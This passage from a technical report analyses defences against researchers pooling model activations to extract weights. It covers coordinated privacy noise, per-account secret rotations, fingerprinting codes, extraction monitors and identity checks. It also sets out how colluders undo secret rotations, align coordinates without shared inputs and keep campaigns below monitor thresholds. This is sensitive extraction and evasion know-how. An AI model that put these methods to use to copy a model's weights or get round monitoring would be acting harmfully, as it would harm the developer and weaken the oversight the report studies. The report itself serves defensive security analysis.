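In the bottom row, full coordination gives all 100 researchers the same noisy answer. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* examines which kinds of noise a system can coordinate in this way. Ordinary Gaussian and Laplace noise can be coordinated, but the discrete Gaussian, a version for whole numbers, cannot in general, because adding more noise to an answer with discrete Gaussian noise does not always produce another answer with discrete Gaussian noise.

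Coordination reduces accuracy only slightly when the method suits the noise. In experiments with randomly chosen budgets and noise added on each user's device, the main method in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* kept every recipient's error within 1.4 times the best possible for that recipient alone. An older approach splits the budget into slices and averages the results. With Laplace noise and ten equal slices, its best answer has ten times the variance of an answer that spends the whole budget at once.

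Zhang and He measured how many more queries a fixed budget could cover. They gave each analyst 4,000 random questions about a census dataset. Compared with independent noise, coordinated noise helped only slightly with two analysts, but with six it let the system answer roughly two to four times as many queries, because similar questions from different analysts no longer used up the budget separately. Storing past answers also let the system keep answering repeated questions without using more of the budget.

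These systems make different assumptions about collusion. Zhang and He assume that law or regulation forbids analysts from sharing answers, and treat collusion as a breach that the system should withstand. They also consider giving a full budget to each group of analysts that the administrator believes will not collude with the others. If there are five groups and they do collude, the total loss can reach five times the budget. Relying on the administrator's belief would be risky in academic research, where sharing data is routine.

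Coordinated noise would protect model internals less than it protects databases, because someone solving for a matrix can use thousands of different prompts, and the noise in those answers would normally be independent. An attacker could also change a prompt so slightly that the activation hardly changes, and get fresh noise on almost the same numbers. To prevent this, the developer would have to recognise near-copies and reuse the noise, which none of these papers tested.

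### Dividing one budget among honest researchers

Even without attackers, a shared budget has to be divided among researchers. If they take what they want until it runs out, those who start early can use it all. Equal shares prevent this but waste some of the budget, because two groups with the same question each use part of their share to get the same answer.

*Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy for Online Query Answering* (Pujol, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines conditions for a fair compromise. Each analyst owns a share of the privacy budget and can use it alone or join a group. The sharing incentive requires that joining never leave an analyst worse off than working alone. A stricter condition, analyst monotonicity, requires that a newcomer who brings a share of the budget never make existing members worse off.

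Existing methods can fail these tests when questions arrive one at a time. Pujol and colleagues simulated two analysts, Alice and Bob, who had equal shares and the same list of questions about different halves of a database. The more often Alice asked first, the more unequal their results became. Pujol and colleagues also proved that any method that keeps the sharing incentive can answer only a limited number of queries, because it has to reserve some of the budget for people who have not asked yet. That limit grows with the number of analysts.

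One proposed solution stores and reuses answers. It meets all the fairness conditions but is still subject to the limit. The other avoids the limit by choosing at random which analyst may ask the next question. This would be awkward for laboratories that need a thousand activations one week and none for the next six months.

Model internals would make sharing more attractive in one respect, because every group can use the same pairs. Suppose 40 groups divide 8,000 pairs equally and get 200 each. If they instead agree to spend half the budget on 4,000 shared pairs from common prompts and divide the rest, each group can use 4,100 pairs, including 100 for its own questions. But a group that needs 150 pairs from unusual prompts is worse off, so this would break the sharing incentive for that group.

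Newcomers would be a bigger problem. Analysts in Pujol and colleagues' scheme bring their own share of the budget when they join, but the number of pairs needed to solve for a matrix does not increase when another university signs up. If the number of groups doubles to 80, each group's private share falls from 100 pairs to 50. The developer can reserve part of the budget for later applicants, but only by giving current researchers less.

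## Giving each account differently transformed answers

A shared budget protects the weights by leaving each researcher with very little access. A developer could allow more if the answers it gave one account were useless to another. One way is to give every account the same activations in a different secret coordinate system, so that the coordinates of pooled answers don't match. The published tests used image and graph models, so the conclusions below about language models are inferences.

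### Rotating activations

Suppose a layer's activations have only two numbers each. One prompt gives P = (5, 0) and another gives Q = (5, 5). The developer picks a secret rotation for each account and applies it to everything that account receives. Account A's rotation turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). Account B's rotation is a quarter turn, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x).

| | Original | Account A | Account B |
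|---|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Q | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | (−5, 5) |
| Distance from P to Q | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both researchers measure the correct distance between P and Q, but the individual numbers have changed. P and Q originally had the same first number, and they no longer do in either account. If the researchers pool their data and compare A's version of P with B's version of Q, they get a distance of 8.1.

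The same mismatch would disrupt attempts to solve for a weight matrix. If the developer applied different rotations to the matrix's inputs and outputs for each account, each account's pairs would fit a different matrix. Nine researchers with 1,000 pairs each would have nine incomplete sets of equations. But someone with 8,192 pairs from one account could still solve for that account's version of the matrix, so the developer would also need to cap the number of pairs per account.

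### B4B and its Sybil tests

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence of this kind for image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors for other programs to use. It is based on the observation that an honest user usually has one narrow task, such as reading house numbers, while someone copying the encoder needs vectors from all over its range.

B4B measures this by sorting vectors into 4,096 buckets, with similar vectors tending to land in the same one, and tracking the fraction c that each account has filled. Typical single tasks filled less than 30% after 50,000 queries. Varied pictures from ImageNet filled about 80% after 100,000. B4B then adds random noise to the account's answers. With the main settings, the noise has a standard deviation of

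10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5c) − 1)

This is about 0.0002 when 30% of the buckets are full and 0.5 when 76% are full, which is enough to make classifiers trained on the vectors do no better than guessing.

An attacker could avoid the noise by spreading the queries over several accounts, so B4B also gives each account its own secret transformation. The transformation can shuffle the vector's numbers, insert constants, convert the vector to binary, or apply an affine map, which is a linear map plus a fixed shift. The main tests used affine maps. The table shows how accurately classifiers built on the original or copied encoder sorted small photographs into ten classes. Random guessing would score 10%.

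| User | Queries | Accuracy without B4B | Accuracy with B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | Whole task | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Copier, one account | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Copier, one account | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Copier, two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | Not reported | 39.6% |
| Copier, four accounts | 4 × 25,000 | Not reported | 34.0% |
| Copier, six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | Not reported | 26.6% |

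With 100,000 queries, two accounts produced a much better copy of the encoder than one account did, though the copy was still poor. Dubiński and colleagues' argument that adding more accounts makes the attack impractical depends on their test design. They held the total at about 100,000 queries, and each account used 10,000 of them on pictures shared with another account, to work out how the two accounts' coordinates were related. Ten accounts would therefore have had no queries left for copying the encoder. An attacker who can open more accounts can probably also send more queries. Even with the total fixed, five accounts did better than two at copying the encoder's ability to read house numbers.

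*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) found the opposite trend when it adapted B4B to graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as research papers with shared authors. ADAGE divides the network into closely linked communities and adds more noise as an account's queries cover more of them. On a network of 3,025 papers, it cut the accuracy of one copied model from 87% to 32%, while users who stayed within one community still got about 88%. But when an attacker used several accounts and converted between their coordinates, the copy's accuracy rose from 54% with two accounts to 71% with 20.

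Xu and colleagues still consider the attack unattractive because converting between 20 accounts took over six hours, about 1,107 times as long as training a model from scratch. By that ratio, training from scratch took about 20 seconds. A frontier model takes far more computing to train, so six hours would be negligible by comparison.

Both defences would also misclassify some interpretability research. A team training a probe for deception might stay within a small region of the model's activations, but a team building a large dictionary needs activations from every kind of text and would look like it was copying the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that honest users with very varied queries face heavier penalties.

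Attackers can also try to remove the noise. In the ADAGE tests, repeating each query up to 200 times and averaging the answers barely helped, and 2,000 repetitions still left the copy about 14 points less accurate than one made without the defence. A defender could block averaging by reusing the same noise whenever a query is repeated. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to clean up altered vectors, which improved the accuracy of copied encoders by up to 24.63% against other defences.

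### What it costs to convert between accounts

Colluders can undo a secret rotation if they send some of the same prompts. In the two-dimensional example, one shared prompt is enough. Account A's version of P is (3, 4) and B's is (0, 5), so rotating A's coordinates by about 37 degrees counterclockwise gives B's. The same rotation takes A's version of Q, (−1, 7), to (−5, 5), which is what B received.

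Working out a secret linear map in d dimensions is the same problem as solving for a weight matrix, so colluders need d independent shared inputs. They need d − 1 for a rotation and d + 1 for an affine map. A shuffle is much weaker, because a single shared vector reveals it if all the numbers in the vector are different. The colluders match equal numbers across their answers, much as Li and colleagues did when they defeated shuffling in small language models.

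Suppose each account may collect s vectors. The first account can contribute s new vectors, but every later account must use d of its vectors on shared inputs, so it contributes only s − d new ones. The table shows how many accounts are needed to collect a million different activations from a model of width 8,192.

| Cap per account | Accounts without secret maps | Accounts with secret linear maps |
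|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | No number is enough |
| 10,000 | 100 | 549 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 11 |

With a cap of 10,000, an attacker paying $1.24 per account would spend $681 instead of $124. The extra cost almost disappears with larger caps. Noise raises the number of shared inputs needed, and Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 for vectors of 2,048 numbers, about five times the minimum.

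A cap of 1,000 looks much safer, because 1,000 shared inputs reveal the map in at most 1,000 of the 8,192 dimensions, but colluders may not need an exact conversion. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, attacked a database whose owner had hidden the records with a secret rotation. An attacker who knew four of the 16-dimensional records could estimate another to within 7%, with a probability above 80%. A partial conversion might be enough for activations too, because they vary much more in some dimensions than in others.

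Colluders with enough data don't need shared inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced *vec2vec*, which translates between the vectors of different text encoders without any matching pairs. Dar (2025) developed *mini-vec2vec*, a version that needs less computation. It finds clusters in each encoder's vectors, then matches clusters across the two sets by how similar each one is to the others in its own set. With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, all from different sentences, this took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The resulting translation picked the correct match from 8,192 candidates at least 96% of the time.

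Those encoders were trained separately, whereas two accounts with secret rotations would receive vectors from the same model, which should be easier to align. An account capped at 1,000 vectors has far fewer than Dar used, but a team with enough vectors for dictionary learning would have far more. Secret rotations would therefore protect best where accounts are already limited to few vectors.

### Research that survives a secret rotation

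A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. If w is the probe, x the activation and R the rotation, then (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x. A researcher who trains on rotated activations will therefore find a rotated probe that works equally well. Tests of B4B support this, as affine maps alone lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers on the ten-class photographs only from 90.41% to 90.24%. Binary vectors were harder to convert between accounts but reduced honest users' accuracy more, to 88.78% on those photographs and from 75% to 68% on house numbers.

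A rotation also leaves measures of similarity unchanged, because it preserves lengths, distances and angles. Giannella and colleagues note that common clustering methods give exactly the same groups on rotated data. A general affine map can stretch the data and change these results.

Transforming the answers prevents research on specific neurons. A neuron corresponds to one position in a layer's list of numbers. In the example, the first number in account A is 0.6 times the first neuron minus 0.8 times the second, and in a real layer it could mix thousands of neurons. A researcher could not find out what neuron 1,204 responds to. Shuffling the numbers would keep each neuron intact and hide only its position, but it is the easiest transformation to undo.

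Comparing features between laboratories would also be difficult. Two teams could each build a dictionary of features, but the dictionaries would be in different coordinates, so neither team could apply a probe that the other had published. They could agree on a set of anchor prompts and describe every activation by its similarity to those anchors, which stays the same under any rotation. Dar calls this method relative representations. But the anchors are shared inputs, and with enough of them the teams could convert all their data to the same coordinates, so the developer cannot allow full comparison and still prevent pooling. The developer knows every account's map, so it could instead convert individual probes on request and count each one against the shared budget.

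Secret coordinates would not suit logits, because a researcher has to know which score belongs to which token. The same problem arises with class probabilities, and ADAGE does not apply secret maps to them.

### Coordinating random choices in text

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a developer can match those choices across accounts, even though text has no coordinates to rotate. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) sort queries into buckets by meaning. The random numbers for each answer depend on the bucket and on how many questions the account has already asked in it. A user who repeats a question on one account still gets independent answers. But the fifth question in a bucket uses the same random numbers on every account, so accounts that ask similar things get similar answers.

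In the extreme case, 50 accounts that each ask the same question 20,000 times get 20,000 different answers in total instead of a million. The standard upper limit on a copy's error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so it would be about seven times larger than with a million different answers.

The measured effect was smaller. A small Llama model scored 43.6% on school mathematics problems before distillation, 73.4% after training on a larger model's ordinary answers and 62.7% after training on coordinated answers. Across five combinations of model and test, training on coordinated answers produced between 56% and 81% of the improvement gained from ordinary ones. These experiments assumed that similar questions shared their random numbers 70% of the time.

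In the image tests, the defense was much weaker when coordination was imperfect. With full coordination, a score measuring how much the copy's images differed from real ones rose from 8.5 to 29.8, where higher is worse. When only 70% of the randomness was shared and 70% of queries went to the right bucket, the score rose only to 9.2.

Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller could send similar questions from one account or rephrase them so that they fall into different buckets. Their language tests also covered only copies that learned by imitation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined an earlier defence that distorts the answers themselves, and concluded that it breaks easily when copiers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task.

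Academics who run large evaluations from many accounts would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access to uncoordinated answers. The method is of little use for internal access, because computing the activations for a fixed text normally involves no random choice.

### Marks that identify who leaked

If someone leaks activations in one account's secret coordinates, the developer can identify the account by checking which account's transformation fits. But colluders who convert their files to one account's coordinates would expose only that account. A fingerprinting code is designed to catch members of such a group. At many positions in the data, the developer raises a number slightly for some accounts and lowers it slightly for others, giving each account a unique pattern. Colluders can compare their copies, find where they differ and mix the versions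 to obscure their patterns.

Suppose the developer decides each change by a coin toss, and ten colluders assemble a leaked copy by taking each number from a random member of the group. The copy will match an innocent account at about 50% of positions. It will match each colluder at about 55%, because one number in ten comes from that person and half of the rest agree by chance. Over 100 positions, a colluder will have about 55 matches and an innocent account about 50, but the count typically varies by five through chance. Over 10,000 positions, the counts will be about 5,500 and 5,000, with a typical chance variation of only 50.

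With 100 colluders, each one's match rate falls to 50.5%, and the developer needs a million positions for equally clear evidence. In general, with c colluders and a code of length L, each colluder's matches exceed the number expected by chance by an amount proportional to L/c, while chance variation grows with √L. L must therefore grow with c² for the excess to stand out. L must also grow with the logarithm of the number of accounts, because each innocent account is another chance for a false match.

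This argument covers one way of mixing copies, but Gábor Tardos proved that the length of any code must grow at least with the square of the number of colluders, c. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), an earlier code by Dan Boneh and James Shaw had a length proportional to c⁴ log n, and Tardos reduced this to c² log n. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) notes that Boneh and Shaw had also proved that a code without randomness cannot avoid errors completely.

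Tardos's original formula for the number of marks needed is 100c² ln(n/ε), where c is the number of colluders, n is the number of researchers and ε here is the allowed chance of error. To catch ten colluders among 400 researchers with an error chance of one in 1,000, the developer would need about 129,000 marks. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues found in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that codes about five times shorter can be enough at typical error rates. An allowance of 1,000 activations with 8,192 numbers each contains 8.2 million numbers, so there would be plenty of room for the marks.

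Similar codes can work in text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes how to trace at least one member of a colluding group if the leaked text contains enough marked passages. Tracing time grows in proportion to the number of users, which would hardly matter for a few hundred researchers.

Marks help only after marked data surfaces. Colluders who use their activations to solve for a matrix or train a copy may never release the activations themselves, and the marks may not survive in the matrix or the copy. If an intruder leaks activations from a stolen account, the marks will identify the researcher who owns it.

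## Finding accounts that act together

To stop a leak before it happens, a developer has to notice that several accounts belong to one actor or are collecting for a common purpose. It can look for links in the accounts' connection data, including payment method, network address, request metadata and timing, and in the content of their queries. Researchers have tested both kinds of evidence on text models, server logs and image classifiers, so the conclusions below about activations are inferences.

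### Payment, network and timing

Connection data can link accounts whose individual requests look harmless. Anthropic linked the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek by their shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It then used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Anthropic found Moonshot's operation harder to recognise because it used different types of account and reached Claude by different routes. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's accounts disguised their network and payment details, but Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request.

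These clues are less useful for university researchers. Three honest colleagues may share a network address, a computing cluster and a grant that pays their bills, so they look like one person with three accounts. Nine researchers at nine universities who plan to share their files may have none of these in common.

Timing can reveal whether one piece of software is running several accounts. Khilar (2026) measured this in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, using only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. Suppose a script has eight workers that share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and the number stays steady because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. With 40 independent users, the number of busy accounts would vary much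 more.

Khilar divides the variance of the total number of busy accounts by the sum of the variances of the individual accounts. The ratio is 1 for independent users. If each worker is busy a fraction p of the time and picks one of M accounts at random, the ratio is

(1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

With p at 0.8 and M at 40, this is about 0.2.

The method works best when the developer already suspects some of the accounts. In a live test with 742 accounts, Khilar started from a fifth of each pool and used 20 minutes of data to rank all the others. For several common ways of sharing out work, a random account from the pool ranked above a random unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time. For others, it did so 64% to 81% of the time. Khilar also inserted pools into logs from a real AI service, and a search with no initial suspects failed to find them. Some ways of dividing work leave no trace in timing.

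The pool that timing identified most reliably belonged to a simulated company legitimately spreading its work over ten accounts. "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why," Khilar writes. A developer could use timing to find nine research accounts run by one script, but not nine people who run their own scripts and combine the files afterwards.

### Monitoring accounts, windows and pairs

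If the developer finds nothing in the connection data, it can still examine the queries. The oldest monitors judge each account separately. One of them, PRADA, measures how far each new query is from the same client's earlier ones and raises an alarm if the distances don't follow a normal distribution. Such a monitor has little to detect in any one account when an actor spreads the work over many.

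*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that tests a whole window of traffic, regardless of which accounts sent the queries. The detector turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning, then compares the new window with past honest traffic. It adds the average similarity among queries in the new window to the average similarity among past queries, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. The result is close to zero if both sets contain the same mixture of queries.

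With windows of 1,500 queries, the detector gave false alarms on 0.3% of honest windows. It caught 59% of attacks that made up 5% of a window (75 queries), 93.7% of those that made up 10%, and all of those that made up 25% or more. PRADA, adapted to the same test, caught 18.9% of attacks that made up 5% of a window and gave false alarms 7.3% of the time.

Two things limit what a developer can do with this result. The detector flags a window without identifying the accounts responsible. Liu and colleagues also drew their honest test queries from the same collections they had used to set the threshold, so the test did not reflect how real users' interests change from week to week.

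A third approach compares clients with each other. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this for image classifiers. It used the model's internal features to measure how far each client's queries were from typical training images of each class. Queries produced by the same extraction strategy differed from those images in similar ways, so two clients with matching patterns were probably working together. The method identified colluding clients with more than 91% accuracy.

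A service that returns activations already computes the internal features that FDINET needs. But the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, and 30 researchers form 435 pairs. If the test wrongly linked 9% of honest pairs, the developer would have about 39 false links to investigate. Comparing pairs also becomes less effective as a campaign grows, because a large pool of accounts can divide its work so that no two look much alike.

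### Comparing accounts as a group

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a monitor could find a whole group of cooperating accounts from their queries alone. This October study preceded the one on timing and used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024, treating each scrambled internet address as one account. This is only an approximation, because several people can share an address.

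Khilar then replaced some of the honest accounts with 50 colluding ones. The colluding accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, or about 33 each, so none was unusually active.

The monitor converts every query into a vector and summarises each account's queries as a fingerprint of the topics they cover. It then adjusts the fingerprint for what users normally asked about in the previous four weeks, so that it shows how the account differs from ordinary traffic. The monitor looks for accounts that differ in the same direction, picks out the most closely aligned group, and scores how concentrated that group's queries are. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in about 99% of past weeks.

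To see why direction matters, suppose one account's deviation from normal traffic is (4, 0), where the first number measures mathematics and the second cooking. Another account mixes its mathematics problems with ordinary requests, so its deviation is (2, 0). The second deviation is half the size, but both point the same way. Khilar's first detector gave more weight to larger deviations, so a single user with one strong interest could skew its results. An improved version ignored size and compared only directions.

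The thresholds have to be set using data from real past weeks. When Khilar set them once on early weeks, they produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Shuffling accounts to simulate honest weeks also failed, because it broke up the groups that honest users form.

On the development data, monitoring accounts one by one caught at most 1% of campaigns. The test by Liu and colleagues caught 60% of the campaigns that sent generated mathematics problems, but gave false alarms in 11.6% of weeks. Khilar's first detector caught 93% of the same campaigns and gave false alarms in 0.7% of weeks.

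These figures could have been too favorable, because Khilar had made many design choices after seeing results on the same weeks. Khilar therefore stopped changing the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm. The third detector also used directions but scored up to 20 groups a week instead of one.

| Traffic | Size and direction | Direction only | Up to 20 groups |
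|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of mathematics problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen to favour mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark run, ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark run, three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three detectors caught plain campaigns in most weeks, but raised false alarms at about twice the intended rate. Only the direction-based detector caught disguised ones, and its success rate ranged from 50% to 96% depending on the setup. None was much use against campaigns built from real users' prompts.

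The last two rows show that the monitor detects unusual shared interests, whatever the reason for them. An honest team that runs a mathematics benchmark from ten accounts looks the same to it as a campaign to copy the model's mathematical ability. In the development weeks, the mathematics runs set off the first detector 79% to 80% of the time, while runs of a broader benchmark did so in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

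### Why honest groups set the limit

Khilar mainly argues that a monitor can spot a campaign only when its accounts stand out more than any honest group does that week. Honest users act alike without meaning to. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problem, and a company's software may send similar requests from several accounts. The alarm threshold has to be above the level these groups reach, so a campaign that stays below it goes unnoticed.

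Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in one week out of ten, and the developer accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. Even if every false alarm falls in a week when the honest group is present, the monitor can flag that group at most one time in ten. Because the two groups behave identically, the monitor can also catch the campaign at most one time in ten.

If the campaign differs slightly from honest users, the developer can detect it by watching for longer. The average number of weeks is about

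ln(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and D measures how much each week's scores differ with and without the campaign. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. If the colluders halve the difference, it takes about 18. That may be too late if they need only a few thousand answers.

Honest coordination also changes over time. On one of Khilar's measures, it was 1.14 times the level expected by chance in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later ones. A developer would need to measure honest coordination on its own traffic and protect the records it uses to do so. When a campaign had contaminated the weeks used to set the detection threshold, the direction-based detector's success fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping old, frozen records alongside the recent ones.

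Colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts in the 17-week test, far more than a commercial service would expect. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the intended level. In one set of simulations, the first detector's success rate dropped from 100% to zero as the colluders' share fell from 20% to 0.5%. The colluding group would still have scored above the threshold, but the detector no longer picked out the right accounts.

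Connection data can help find colluding accounts. In the development weeks, almost all the accounts that Khilar's first detector flagged were colluders, but it found only 12% to 31% of the campaign, or about 6 to 15 of its 50 accounts. When Khilar instead assumed that other evidence had identified 15 colluders, adding the accounts whose queries were most similar to theirs recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. This worked in groups of up to 10,000 accounts, although Khilar chose the thresholds with hindsight and knew the campaign's size.

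In these experiments, disguised campaigns produced less useful training data. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each campaign. Answers from a plain campaign raised the model's score on a school mathematics test by 10.4 percentage points, while those from campaigns that evaded every detector raised it by at most 4.4. Someone solving for a weight matrix would not face the same trade-off. The equations need independent inputs, which can come from prompts on any subject, so ordinary research prompts would work just as well.

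### A programme with a few dozen researchers

If a programme let 36 researchers in 12 laboratories read activations, nine colluders would be a quarter of all accounts, so finding them would not mean searching for a tiny minority. But there would be only 27 other accounts to compare them with. Khilar's test weeks had at least 64 accounts, and at least 101 when they included a campaign.

The larger problem is that honest laboratories would look like colluders, because members of one team study the same question, reuse the same prompts and often run their experiments together. If such a team is active every week and its queries look the same as the colluders', Khilar's argument implies that a monitor that raises false alarms in no more than 1% of weeks can catch the colluders in no more than 1% of weeks.

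Benchmarks would cause many of the false alarms. If each of the 12 laboratories ran a mathematics benchmark from several accounts once a quarter, and no two did so in the same week, there would be 48 runs a year. At the rate Khilar found, about 38 would set off the alarm.

The content of individual requests may not be enough to distinguish extraction from harmless use either. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists common ways of extracting a model's abilities and notes that each also has harmless uses. One method is to ask a model to grade answers and explain its marks, which researchers also do when they evaluate other models.

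A developer could slow down a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and check whether the work moves to other accounts. Khilar simulated this test and found that it caught every campaign that moved its work. But it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, and it took 12 weeks.

In a programme this small, the developer can ask teams to declare their collaborations when they apply, and could count all use by a team's accounts towards one project limit. An alarm about a declared team would then need little investigation, and staff could question undeclared groups before restricting anyone. This would reduce the harm to wrongly flagged researchers, though it depends on honest declarations.

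Unlike a chat service, the developer would also know which layers each account has requested. It could calculate what a suspected group could solve by pooling its members' answers, as Kesarwani and colleagues did for decision trees. Checking every possible group is impractical, since 36 researchers can form about 94 million groups of nine. A global ledger avoids the search by treating all 36 as one group.

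Neither connection data nor query content would reveal researchers who worked independently and shared their results later. Their queries would reflect their separate projects, and they would exchange files outside the developer's systems.

### Sharing evidence between companies

When an operation uses several providers, each company sees only its own part. Anthropic says, for example, that Zhipu used another American company's model to solve cybersecurity problems and Claude to grade the answers. The US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access compare their records to find such operations.

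How much this helps depends on what the actor wants. Someone distilling a model can combine text from several companies' models to train one copy, but someone solving for a weight matrix needs answers from one particular model, because activations from Claude can't be used to calculate GPT's weights. The important records for that threat come from every cloud service that offers the same model. Evidence from other companies could still show that an applicant had used false accounts there.

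The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an existing agreement that lets its six members share information about weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities and threats, including suspected actors and technical signs of an attack. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in March 2025. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their detection systems. Three of the members now use the Forum to detect distillation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

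The agreement may not cover researchers who pool their data. It defines threats in terms of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, but a researcher in an approved programme is authorised to use the model. Sharing activations with a colleague might break the programme's rules without counting as a threat under the agreement.

Antitrust law is another constraint, because the companies compete with each other. Telling a competitor that certain accounts used the same stolen payment card is relatively easy to defend. But if the companies agreed to refuse the same researchers, US law could treat that as an illegal boycott. Each company would be safer using the shared evidence to make its own decision. Privacy law also restricts sharing. In the European Union, a network address or payment record linked to an identifiable person is personal data, and a company needs a legal basis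 to pass it on.

The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its system to comply with antitrust law, but warns that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine such efforts. Schnabel and Crane discuss a proposed US bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection.

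AI companies have complicated that debate by asking Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption, which would let them slow down development together. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating in November how the law should treat such slowdowns. Sharing evidence about fraudulent accounts restricts competition far less than a joint slowdown would, so the administration's objection doesn't necessarily apply to it.

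## Identity checks and anonymous credentials

To limit each researcher to one allowance, a developer can check applicants' identities before giving them accounts. A check may establish that the applicant is a real person, that this person has no other account, or that the same person is still using the account later. A passport is good evidence that the applicant is a real person. It helps to rule out a second account only if the developer compares it with every document it has already accepted, and it is no evidence of who will use the account later.

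With a cap of 1,000 pairs per account, one actor needs nine accounts to collect the 8,192 pairs required to solve for a large matrix. The actor could invent nine people, open nine accounts with one real passport, or steal nine researchers' logins, so identity checks have to block all three methods.

### What common checks establish

| Check | A real person exists | The person has one account | That person is using it |
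|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | No | No | No |
| Code sent to a phone | Weak evidence | No | Weak evidence |
| University address | Fairly good evidence | No | No |
| Payment card | Weak evidence | No | No |
| Government ID and live selfie | Good evidence, unless faked | Only if the developer looks for duplicates | Only at the moment of the check |

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains why most of these checks are weak. One person can get several email addresses, phone numbers or virtual payment cards, so having different ones doesn't show that two users are different people. A university email address is better evidence that someone exists, because the university has probably met the person.

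Checking a document against a selfie is the strongest of the five, though fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI systems were increasingly able to produce images and video that pass these checks, and those systems have improved since.

Finding duplicates is a separate task. Someone with a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card has three genuine documents with different numbers. The developer has to compare names and birth dates, or faces, to notice that all three belong to one person.

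### What AI companies require in 2026

OpenAI checks users' identities before giving them access to some models and features. Its *API Organization Verification* requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and rejects scans, student cards and company badges. Each person may verify only one account or organisation. The original rule, from April 2025, was looser and let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). One passport could therefore have verified at least four organisations in a year.

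Anthropic's general identity check similarly asks for a physical government ID and possibly a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. Anthropic's description of the check, *Identity verification on Claude*, does not state a limit of one account per person.

The companies' strictest published rules apply to cybersecurity programmes, which give approved users stronger models or fewer refusals. These programmes do not provide activations, but they show what developers ask for when they consider access sensitive.

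| Programme | Who can join | Main checks | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, individual route | Adults with a paid plan | Government ID | Physical security key |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Government ID, possible selfie, business details | Multi-factor, and phishing-resistant from 15 December |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same, plus proof of security work and staff background checks | Phishing-resistant, on devices the organisation controls |
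| Google Fairwind | Selected organisations | Background check on the organisation | Phishing-resistant, with a separate login for each user |

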